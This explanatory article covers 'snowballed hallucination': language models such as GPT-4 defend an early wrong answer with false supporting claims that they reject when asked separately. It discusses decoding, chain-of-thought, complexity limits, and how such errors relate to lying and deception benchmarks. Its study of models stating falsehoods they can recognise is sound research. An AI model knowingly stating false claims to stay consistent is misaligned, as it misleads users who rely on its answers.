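# Snowballed hallucination: how a language model's early wrong answer leads it into further false claims

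## How a language model writes an answer, and why it sometimes states falsehoods

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, from the text so far, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which sometimes state falsehoods. A snowballed hallucination is a false claim that a model makes up to support a wrong answer it has already given.

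*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) opens with the standard example. The researchers asked GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, whether 9677 is a prime number, meaning one divisible only by 1 and itself. GPT-4 answered that it is not, and gave the factorisation 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In fact 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. The researchers then opened a new session, in which GPT-4 could not see its earlier answer, and asked whether 13 divides 9677. GPT-4 correctly answered that it does not.

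GPT-4's false factorisation of a four-digit prime is more surprising than its initial wrong answer about the number, because the model could apparently identify the factorisation as false.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. "No" is a single token, while a long number or a rare surname usually takes several. To produce a token, the network reads the context, which consists of the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and what the model has written so far. It then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

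The model doesn't change tokens it has already written. Once "No" is in the context, it stays there and is part of the input each time the model chooses another token. The model can add an apology and a correction later, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a limited number of cases, but the error remains in the text for both the reader and the model.

The model also computes each token in a single pass through the network, with the same number of layers whether the token completes a familiar phrase or answers a hard problem. The school method for testing whether 9677 is prime is to divide it by every prime up to its square root, which takes 25 divisions, from 2 up to 97. A model that opens its reply with "No" has had only one pass in which to do that work or find a shortcut. If it had written out the divisions first, it would have had another pass for each token of the working,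 and the results would have been in the context when it gave its answer.

Choosing a token from the probabilities is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. If the network gives token *i* a raw score *z*, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*t*), where *t* is the temperature. Suppose that at *t* = 1 a model gives "No" 70% and "Yes" 30%. At *t* = 0.5 the share of "No" rises to about 84%, and at *t* = 2 it falls to about 60%. As *t* approaches zero, the draw turns into greedy decoding.

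Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. It can therefore discard a text that begins with a probable but wrong word in favor of one whose first word is less probable but whose later words are more probable. Of the three methods, only beam search can drop an early wrong word before the user sees it, although it doesn't change the earlier tokens in the texts it keeps.

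Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main experiments, so the "No" about 9677 was the token with the highest probability under GPT-4, not an unlucky random draw. "Yes" may have been nearly as probable, but the gap is unknown because OpenAI did not give outsiders access to the model's scores. The text that followed would have been the same either way, because greedy decoding adds only the chosen token to the context, not its probability.

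### Why chat models put the answer first

A language model is trained in two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjust it whenever it predicts badly. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common in its training text. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers teach the model to answer by training it on requests paired with good replies, and often also on human judgements of which of two replies is better.

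People usually answer a yes/no question with yes or no first and explain afterwards, and Zhang and colleagues expected language models, especially instruction-tuned ones, to do the same. On their test questions, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of those from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Most of the other replies gave an answer within a few words, for instance by first stating that there is no record of such a senator.

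These figures are better evidence of the habit than of its cause. The study tested only chat models, so it offers no comparison with an untuned model, and the pattern is common enough in ordinary writing that pretraining alone might produce some of it. Tuning is still a plausible contributor, because developers openly want the answer to come first. When OpenAI updated its fast ChatGPT model in February 2026, it described replies that put the most important information up front, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. That August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compared two replies to someone who asked whether they could cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. OpenAI preferred the newer reply, which opens with "Yes", partly because it "answers the real question first".

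Answering first is helpful to the cyclist. It is also fairly safe, since the forecast was presumably in the context before the model wrote its first word, and the model only had to report it. The 9677 question came with no such information. By answering it first, the model committed to an answer before doing any of the work, and then wrote an explanation for whatever the first token happened to be.

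### Working before the answer

The obvious remedy is step-by-step prompting, in which the user tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The best-known version adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question, a phrase that Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues. Researchers call the resulting text a chain of thought. As the prime-number example suggests, it helps because the intermediate results become tokens that later steps can use, so the model can spread a problem too long for one step over many.

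Developers train reasoning models to apply the same idea. Without being asked, these models write out their working at length, often with checks and reversals, before they answer. OpenAI's o1 introduced many people to this type of model in 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone could download. A reasoning model still writes one token at a time and cannot erase, so a mistake in its working also stays in the context. But the model has a chance to find the mistake before it answers the user.

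By the end of 2026 all the leading developers offer models that reason, but most people's questions don't necessarily go to them. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, and what they get depends on their plan and the buttons they press. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, describes the Instant setting as the one for everyday questions. People on the free plan and the cheap Go plan get a small model named Luna by default and can press a Think button for harder questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the button makes the same small model reason for longer rather than switching to a stronger one. Paying subscribers can choose among several levels of thinking.

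The best evidence on how often people choose reasoning models is from 2025. Before OpenAI began automatically routing harder questions to a reasoning model, reasoning models accounted for under 1% of use among free users and 7% among Plus subscribers. Routing raised those figures to 7% and 24%. The figures come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic routing for free and Go users, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Free users now have to ask for reasoning again, and most of them didn't when they last had to. So at the end of 2026, most everyday chats probably still get a quick answer with little or no working before it, while reasoning is probably common among paying users and on difficult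 tasks. This is an inference from defaults and old habits, and the Think button may have changed those habits somewhat.

The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI now uses one model for both quick and slow replies on its Plus and Pro plans. The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-6 can begin its reply while it is still reasoning and add to it in stages. This shortens the user's wait, but it also means that a reasoning model can again show the reader a conclusion before it has finished reasoning.

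### Hallucination and the missing fact

A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a language model presents as fact. In 2023, for example, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Some researchers prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation" because "hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things, but "hallucination" remains in common use.

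The common explanation for these falsehoods is a knowledge gap, meaning that the model lacks the fact or skill the question calls for and produces something plausible instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student guessing at a hard exam question, and argue that the way developers train and score models rewards guessing. On this view, the natural remedy is to supply what is missing. One way to do this is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the context for the model to use. Many chatbots now do this routinely, and it is plainly the right kind of help for a question about an obscure date or a recent event.

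*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable models seem to their users, reviews two explanations besides the argument about guessing. One is a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input. The other is that models are tuned on human judgements, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a model that learns to please them will sometimes say something false. The proof is too general to explain much about any particular error, and the second explanation does not fit the prime question, because the user had expressed no opinion.

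The same review also cites evidence that is hard to reconcile with the view that models state falsehoods only because they lack knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions (their confidence roughly matches how often they are right) and can assess their own answers. If so, a model may have usable information that a statement is false and still write it.

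The 9677 exchange looks like a case of this. A knowledge gap could well explain the opening "No", since GPT-4 may have had no way to test whether a four-digit number is prime in one step. But a gap does not explain the false factorization 13 × 745 well, because GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor when asked about that alone. It is also unclear what a search could have retrieved to help with this second error. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 questions that listed every available flight between cities. GPT-4 had the information it needed, but it still cited flights that were not on the list.

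One correct "No" about the number 13 is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that said "No" to every question about divisors would also have been right. The two sessions also differed in more than one way. In the first, the text GPT-4 was processing included its own wrong verdict, and it had to come up with a factor. In the second, the verdict was gone, and it only had to judge a factor that someone else proposed. The network was the same both times, so the reason it stated a falsehood in one session and rejected it in the other must lie in the text it was processing and what the question required.

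## What counts as a snowballed hallucination

GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 is a snowballed hallucination because it meets three conditions:

1. The model commits to a false answer, as GPT-4 did by writing that 9677 is not prime.
2. It then makes a false claim in support of that answer, such as 13 × 745 = 9677.
3. The same model rejects the claim in a recognition test, in which someone asks about it in a new session, without the earlier answer in the context.

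If the model affirms the claim in the new session, Zhang and colleagues do not count it as a snowballed hallucination. The label therefore depends on the model as well as the claim. If a weaker model also wrote 13 × 745 = 9677, but answered in a new session that 13 is a factor of 9677, the same sentence would be an ordinary error.

### Flights, senators and one failed test

Zhang and colleagues drew their cases from three sets of questions, about prime numbers, airline routes and US senators. In the clearest example, they listed one-way flights between cities named by letters and asked GPT-4 whether a series of flights led from City F to City I. GPT-4 said yes and gave the route F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B, B to I. The list includes four of these flights but not the one from City K to City G, and no other listed flight connects the two halves of the route. In a new session, the researchers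 gave GPT-4 the same list and asked whether City K to City G was a valid flight. GPT-4 answered that there was no such direct flight. This example meets all three conditions, and a missing fact can't explain the error, because GPT-4 had the list both times.

The senator question was whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, who it claimed had graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and then studied at Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, it correctly answered that Hale had represented New Hampshire, but it also answered that his alma mater was Bowdoin, not the University of Pennsylvania.

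Zhang and colleagues count this as a snowballed hallucination, and it meets the conditions if attending the law school makes Pennsylvania Hale's alma mater. But it is a less clear example than the flight. GPT-4 had already named Bowdoin in its first answer, and "alma mater" often means the college where someone took a first degree, so both answers could describe a man who went to Bowdoin and then studied law in Pennsylvania. Asking whether Hale attended the law school would have been a clearer test.

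GPT-4 wrongly named Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, as a senator who had attended Dartmouth College. When Zhang and colleagues asked about this separately, GPT-4 repeated the error and added that Smith graduated from Dartmouth in 1917. They therefore do not count this case as a snowballed hallucination. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 did not know where Smith went to college.

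Leaving such cases out is reasonable, but the 1917 date complicates the explanation a little, because the recognition test was also a yes/no question. GPT-4 again wrote "Yes" first and then supplied a false detail to match. A model can commit to a wrong answer in the test as it can in the original exchange. Failing the test is some evidence that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge, but it might still have named the right college if the researchers had asked where Smith studied instead.

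### How it differs from similar failures

Some errors start with the user. The question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" contains a false premise, and a model that answers with a name has accepted it. A model may also agree with a user's mistaken opinion, which *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) calls sycophancy and describes as giving responses that fit the user's beliefs instead of the truth. The questions about primes, flights and senators contained no false statement and no hint of what the user hoped to hear, so the model made the first error itself.

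Researchers had also known for years that one error in generated text can lead to others, for instance in machine translation. Zhang and colleagues present the model's ability to recognize its error as their addition to that work. Error propagation doesn't require this ability. A model that misremembers a birth year and therefore gets the person's age wrong has propagated an error, whether or not it could have given the right year in another session.

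An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model says that 9675 is not prime because its digits add up to 27, a multiple of 3. This reason is true and sufficient, but the model may have written "No" only because the number ends in 5. The explanation would then be unfaithful but contain no false claim, so it could not be a snowballed hallucination. GPT-4's factorisation of 9677 may well have been both unfaithful and false, since GPT-4 gave its answer before it wrote down any factors.

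Lying is the concept closest to snowballed hallucination. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define it as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept the statement as true. To find out what a model believes, they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief. Zhang and colleagues' recognition test is similar but less strict, because it did not repeat questions to check for consistency.

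A snowballed hallucination differs from a lie in intent. Ren and colleagues write prompts that give the model a reason to deceive, and they treat intent as part of the situation instead of measuring it separately. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly calls an answer a lie only when the model knows the correct one and has an instruction or incentive to say something else, such as a salesperson's role. Nobody gave GPT-4 a reason to mislead anyone about 9677. Counting a model's tendency to agree with its own first answer as an incentive would classify many ordinary mistakes as lies.

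Some definitions of lying don't require intent. *Truth is Universal* (2024), a study of how models represent truth internally, defines lying and deceiving as "knowingly outputting false statements". By that definition, a snowballed hallucination is a lie if the model knew the claim was false as it wrote it. Whether a correct answer in a later session is evidence of that depends on whether recognizing a claim as false later indicates that the model knew this while writing it.

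### Hard cases

A correct answer can come with invented reasons. Zhang and colleagues noticed that step-by-step prompting sometimes led to the right answer through invalid reasoning. Suppose a model writes that 9685 is not prime because 7 × 1383 = 9685. The answer is right, but the product is 9681. Even if the model would reject 7 as a factor when asked, this is not a snowballed hallucination, because the answer it committed to was true. A count that starts from wrong answers will therefore miss such cases, which is slightly awkward, since the model may have done exactly what GPT-4 did with 9677 and answered first, then found a factor to fit the answer.

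A false conclusion can also follow validly from a false premise. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so a model that has wrongly said 9677 is not prime could validly conclude that it has a prime factor of 97 or less. This claim would count as a snowballed hallucination if the model rejected it in a new session, but asking whether 9677 has such a factor is equivalent to asking whether it is prime, and the model would probably get it wrong again. GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 doesn't follow from its verdict, which implies only that some such factor exists, not that 13 is one.

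A snowballed hallucination is different from a cascading hallucination, which *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes in systems that retrieve documents and then reason over them in several stages. In a cascade, one stage produces a factual error, and the next treats it as valid context and produces output that is false but consistent with that context. The error must also persist or grow. A valid deduction from an inaccurate document meets these conditions, whether or not the model would reject the conclusion if asked about it separately.

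The false commitment can also come in an intermediate step. In one step-by-step attempt, GPT-3.5 wrote that City E had three outgoing flights when it had only two. It listed a nonexistent flight to City C as the third, then chose that flight in the next step. In a separate session, it could tell that the flight did not exist. Zhang and colleagues count the invented flight as a snowballed hallucination and the miscount as the error that led to it.

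An answer is harder to classify when the model corrects itself partway through. Suppose GPT-4 had answered "No" and given the false factorisation, but then noticed that 13 × 745 is 9685 and concluded that 9677 is prime. The factorisation would still meet all three conditions if GPT-4 also rejected it in a new session, but the user would get the right answer. Zhang and colleagues generally scored direct answers by whether they began with "Yes" or "No", so this one would have counted as wrong.

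It seems better to record the claim and the final answer separately. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to do this for long chains of reasoning. Its annotation scheme marks each sentence as hallucinated or not, then records whether the text as a whole accepts the claim, corrects it, or rejects it without a replacement. In these terms, the imaginary reply contains a snowballed hallucination that the model later corrected.

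### What recognition shows

When a model recognizes that its own claim is false, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it because it was keeping its explanation consistent with its first answer. They word this cautiously, writing in the 2023 version that GPT-4 "appears to 'know'" that 13 is not a factor. There are at least two other possible explanations. Checking a claim may be easier than producing one, or the model may tend to say "No".

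There is good evidence that models can have knowledge and fail to use it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three small open models each trivia question six times. They counted a model as having the answer only if it was right all six times, and as lacking it only if it was never right. They then changed the prompt, for example by adding a persona or by placing wrong answers to other questions before the real one. The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions whose answers they had, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. An instruction to be factual, whatever problems the text contained, fixed 9% to 51% of these errors, but at most about 3% of the errors where the model lacked the answer.

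This standard is stricter than recognition because the model has to produce the right answer, not just reject a wrong one. Of the cases above, Hale comes closest to meeting it, because GPT-4 named Bowdoin without prompting in both sessions.

The number 9677 is prime, and no flight connects the two halves of the route, so once GPT-4 had given the wrong answer, any specific support it offered had to be false. It could have avoided a second error only by being vague or retracting its answer. Checking a specific claim can be much easier than answering the original question. For example, 13 × 745 = 9677 must be wrong because 3 × 5 = 15, so the product has to end in 5.

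Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. To produce a valid statement, a model must in effect decide whether each candidate statement is valid, so producing is in some sense harder than checking. They prove a version of this for models straight out of pretraining:

*error rate in generating* ≥ 2 × *error rate in checking* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. The checking task uses an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If there are far more ways to be wrong than right and the model is well calibrated, a 10% error rate in checking implies an error rate of at least about 20% in generating. However, the checker in the proof uses the probabilities a model gives to statements, not its replies to questions. The result also sets only a minimum for the generation error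 rate, so a model could check perfectly and still generate many errors.

Experiments mostly suggest that models are better at checking claims than at producing them, with exceptions. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models usually answered separate check questions more accurately than they had stated the same facts in a long answer. In *UQ* (2025), a project that tests models on unsolved questions, the gap between answering and validating grew with model capability, although the trend was noisy and models that answered better did not always validate better. But *RankAlign* (2025) describes mismatches in both directions, where a model may produce an answer that it then fails to verify, or verify one that it fails to produce. When a model's answer and its check disagree, the disagreement doesn't by itself show which is right.

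A model that rejects a claim does not necessarily know better. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* that, in September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and then said that "7+8=15" was false.

A general tendency to answer "No" would be a serious problem for the recognition test, because "No" is always the right answer about a false supporting claim. Braun (2025) found something like this tendency in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice between two options and then as a yes/no question about the first option. In English, the models answered "No" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option. Out of 3,394 questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times and answered "No" 2,145 times.

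Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts look more like a lean towards rejecting whatever statement the question contains. When the question began "Do you disagree", "no" meant choosing the first option. GPT-4o had chosen that option 2,129 times in the neutral form, but now said "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models shifted in the same direction. Either tendency would inflate recognition. The size of the effect on questions about factors or senators is unclear, since Braun used only legal texts and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

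The most direct way to detect such a tendency is to ask about true claims as well. Since 13 does divide 9685, researchers could ask about 9685 in the same words they used for 9677. The share of true claims that a model rejects is its false-alarm rate, and a recognition rate is hard to interpret without it. Li and colleagues built this control into several of their tasks by mixing right and wrong answers. The senator transcripts also contain a small version of it. GPT-4 said "Yes" when asked whether Hale had represented New Hampshire, and wrongly said "Yes" about Smith and Dartmouth, so it did not reject every claim.

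Researchers can also avoid yes/no questions by asking, for example, for the remainder when 9677 is divided by 13, which is 5, or where Hale went to college. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) used a test of this kind on invented books and articles. Models often gave inconsistent lists of authors when asked repeatedly who wrote an invented work, but they often recalled accurately who wrote a real one.

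It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 failed to use knowledge it had or whether checking a factor is easier for it than producing one. One experiment would leave the wrong verdict in the context and ask GPT-4 whether 13 divides 9677. If it now answered yes, the verdict would have changed its answer to a question it otherwise gets right. If it still answered no, the difficulty was more likely in having to produce a factor. Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity. *Truth is Universal* discusses evidence that true and false statements separate along a direction in this activity, although researchers dispute whether one direction works for every topic. If activity along such a direction marked the factorisation as false while the model was writing it, the case for unused knowledge would be much stronger.

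The three readings can all be partly right, and how much each explains probably varies with the question. Unused knowledge is the most convincing explanation in the Hale case, where GPT-4 gave the correct college without being asked. Easier checking explains the invented flight at least as well as unused knowledge does. A tendency to reject could most easily explain the prime-number cases, since "No" is the right answer for every proposed factor.

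### How later papers widened the word

Many later papers use "snowballing" for almost any error that spreads. Zhang and colleagues encouraged this somewhat when they suggested, in the 2023 version of their paper, that snowballing also occurs in open-ended writing, where one mistake triggers more. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025), on models that describe images, stays fairly close to the original idea. It used GPT-4o to check each description sentence by sentence and count a later hallucination as a snowball if it logically depended on the first one. This definition keeps the link between the errors but drops the recognition test. Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also loosens the link. It measures whether one unsupported claim makes the next more likely, even if the second does nothing to support the first.

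In other papers, the researchers supply the first error. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, alter figures in a financial report and follow them through a chain of AI agents. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, plant a false premise in the third turn of a conversation about an image. Simhi and colleagues' "snowballing" prompts contain wrong answers written in advance, although their six attempts separately establish what the model knows.

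Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, apply the term to false premises and repeated wrong answers, but their example contains neither. In it, a mention of *The Lion King* makes a model more likely to wrongly name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, as a singer born in New York. The mention is a distraction, and the model has given no earlier answer.

Some of these problems may matter more in practice than a false factorisation. But a rate of snowballing from one of these papers is not comparable with a rate from Zhang and colleagues unless both studies require the model to reject its own claim. A model with no better information can also pass on a false figure or build on a false premise, so the spread of an error is not by itself evidence against a knowledge gap.

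## Building questions that a model cannot answer in one step

Zhang and colleagues wrote questions with two properties that they expected to produce snowballed hallucinations. The first, which they call initial committal, is that the question leads the model to answer before it explains. Yes/no questions usually do this, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began almost every reply with "Yes" or "No". The second is that the question is inherently sequential, meaning that each part of the reasoning depends on the one before, and there is too much of it for the model to do in one step.

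The argument needs questions that are hard to answer in one step and a model that answers them before working through them. The model will usually get an easy question right immediately, which leaves no error to justify. If it works through a hard question first, it may still be wrong, but its reasoning won't be a made-up justification for an answer it has already given.

Anyone can confirm the first property by reading the replies. The second is a claim about what the network can compute in one step. Zhang and colleagues base it on complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires.

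### How the researchers made the questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. For the first set, they randomly chose 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked whether each number was prime, so the right answer was always yes.

Each question in the second set asks whether a given US state has ever had a senator whose alma mater was a given college. To choose the colleges, the researchers began with a list of top universities and dropped those that U.S. News & World Report ranked among the ten leading colleges for members of Congress. They then removed by hand every pair of state and college for which the answer was yes, so the right answer is always no. They say they used twelve colleges but list only eleven, and the list omits the University of Pennsylvania, which appears in their New Hampshire example.

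Each question in the third set lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The pattern of flights is the same in every question, but the letters that name the cities change. The right answer is always no.

Zhang and colleagues gave all the questions in each set the same right answer, chosen so that a wrong answer would imply that a factor, a senator or a route exists. A model that defends a wrong answer will usually specify which one, and the researchers can then ask about it. When GPT-4 wrote that 9791 is 13 × 751, they asked in a new session whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 answered no both times.

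Asking about numbers that are not prime would have worked badly. A model that wrongly answered "Yes" for 9685, for example, could have defended its answer by writing that 9685 has no divisors except 1 and itself. That false claim only restates the answer, so the recognition test would have repeated the original question. The drawback of giving every question in a set the same correct answer is that a model can get them all right or wrong through a habit of saying "Yes" or "No", which affects how the error rates should be interpreted.

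Step-by-step prompting helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a great deal on these sets, so Zhang and colleagues added three composite sets, also of 500 questions each, in which every question combines three problems. Questions in the first set list three primes and ask whether any is not prime. Those in the second name a university and three states and ask which states have had a senator who attended the university. Those in the third give three pairs of cities and ask about a route for each. The right answer is still that there is no such number, state or route. Zhang and colleagues expected step-by-step prompting to work less well when a reply had to solve several problems, and in the replies they found the models again committing to answers too early.

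Two of the paper's examples from the composite sets have the wrong answer. One question asks whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime, and 2171 is 13 × 167. Another asks which of North Carolina, Minnesota and Florida have had senators who went to Princeton. The intended answer is none, but David Stone, a senator for North Carolina in the early 1800s, graduated in 1788 from the college that became Princeton. A model that answered either question correctly would have been marked wrong. The error in the prime question may be a misprint in the paper rather than a mistake in the data. The error about Stone is more worrying, because early senators are easy to miss in a check by hand, and the senator sets may contain other cases like this.

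### What one step can compute

Complexity theorists often describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine some bits into one. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output, which is how many operations have to happen one after another.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for inputs of any length and their size grows no faster than some polynomial, such as the square or cube of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All of them except NOT can take any number of inputs. These circuits can multiply and divide whole numbers, but the number of operations they carry out in sequence can't grow with the length of the input.

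Today's language models are transformers, which similarly have a fixed number of layers, each processing all the tokens in the context at the same time. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that whatever a transformer can compute in one step lies within TC⁰. (Merrill also co-wrote the snowballing paper.) Their proof assumes that the network rounds its internal numbers to a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precise numbers than real models use, so the result doesn't depend much on the rounding.

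Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain the idea behind such proofs in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Each part of a layer can be replaced by a small circuit of fixed depth, and these circuits can be joined together. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit.

Zhang and colleagues then have to argue that their questions lie outside TC⁰, which they can support only with conjectures, not proofs. The flight questions are a case of graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path links two points in a network. When connections run both ways, this is one of the hardest problems in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, roughly enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. If connectivity were in TC⁰, everything else in L would be too, which most theorists doubt. The general problem is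 at least as hard when connections run one way, as they do in the flight questions.

The argument that a model cannot test primality in one step is weaker. Zhang and colleagues point out that if primality were in TC⁰, it would also be in L, which would be surprising. But they don't cite any result, like the one for connectivity, showing that other problems would then be in TC⁰ too.

Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question whether TC⁰ differs from P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists would be astonished if the two were equal, but a widely used conjecture can be wrong. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved a different conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies relied.

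### More steps or more layers

These limits apply to a single step, and a model gets more steps by writing out its working. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for a question of *n* tokens:

- About log *n* written steps add little or nothing. Later work showed that the model stays within TC⁰.
- About *n* steps let a model simulate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.
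- About *n*² steps are enough to decide whether a route exists in a network of one-way connections.
- If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which include primality.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches similar conclusions for models that store numbers with a fixed number of bits. These results give a good theoretical reason to expect step-by-step prompting to help, but they show only that suitable networks exist, and a trained model may still make mistakes in its intermediate steps.

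The other way to do more in sequence is to add layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers can solve connectivity for *n* cities, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Their network first records which pairs of cities have a direct flight. Then, in repeated rounds, it records a route from *i* to *j* whenever it has already found one from *i* to some city *k* and another from *k* to *j*. Each round takes two layers and doubles the length of the routes the network can find. Four rounds are enough for 14 cities, or 26 layers in total. With 80 layers, the same method would cover 2.1 billion cities.

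The number of layers probably can't grow much more slowly than this. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) connects transformers to a conjecture that parallel computers need about log *n* rounds to solve connectivity in networks with few connections.

Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta that Zhang and colleagues also tested, has 80 layers and got nearly all of the 14-city questions wrong. This is consistent with the proof, because the network in the proof needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space (2,744 for 14 cities), and some parts of it can look ahead in the text, which chat models can't do. Even without those differences, the proof would show only that the right settings for a network exist, not that training on ordinary text would find them. Still, the proof makes it hard to blame the model's errors on a lack of depth.

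### Does the theory cover these questions?

The theory concerns inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that a transformer might easily solve small cases of the same problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their argument holds only above a certain level of hardness, but they don't show that their questions reach that level, and there is good reason to think none do.

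The flights are the clearest case. One of the questions in the paper asks whether a series of flights goes from City B to City E. It lists the flights in no particular order, but they form two separate trees:

| Start | First flight to | Second flight to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | F | D or K |
| B | M | I or J |
| N | G | C or L |
| N | H | A or E |

The quickest way to solve this is to work backwards. The only flight into E comes from H, and the only flight into H comes from N. These two look-ups lead to N, which isn't B and has no incoming flights, so there is no route from B to E.

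Zhang and colleagues always chose a starting city with no incoming flights and a destination in the other tree with no outgoing flights. This rules out some shortcuts. For example, a model could answer with a single look-up if the destination had no incoming flights. But because the two trees have the same shape, this choice also makes all 500 questions identical except for their letters.

No route in this pattern has more than two flights, so a circuit only has to check whether there is a direct flight or a city where the traveller could change planes. It can check every city at once and combine the results with an OR gate. The circuit's depth does not grow with the number of cities, so the question would stay within TC⁰ even with thousands more trees of the same kind. Connectivity is hard in general because routes can get longer as the number of cities grows.

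The prime numbers are also too small for the theory to matter. Any non-prime number below 20,000 that is greater than 1 has a prime factor of at most 141, and there are only 34 primes up to 141. These divisions don't depend on each other's results, so a network could do them all in parallel. It could also memorize the answers, since the range contains only 2,094 primes. Primality becomes a problem for this kind of circuit when the numbers get long, because the number of possible factors grows exponentially with the number of digits.

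Zhang and colleagues apply the complexity argument only to the other two question sets, not to the senator questions. Finding a senator who fits both a state and a college is a search through stored facts, and a model could in principle check each senator separately. This may well be hard to do in one step, since the model would have to recall many biographies at once, but the theory gives no reason to think it impossible.

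Zhang and colleagues write that a model forced to answer in one step "will necessarily sometimes commit to an incorrect answer". For a problem outside TC⁰, the theorem implies that a model will get some sufficiently large case wrong, but it doesn't establish how many cases the model will get wrong. A model could fail in the worst case and still be right almost every time. On a set where the right answer never changes, a model could score 100% in one step by always giving that answer.

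So the theorem does not guarantee that the questions were too hard to answer in one step. That claim comes from observing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the results support it fairly well. The models got most of the questions wrong when they answered at once, and the two GPT models did far better when they reasoned first.

### What models can now do without written reasoning

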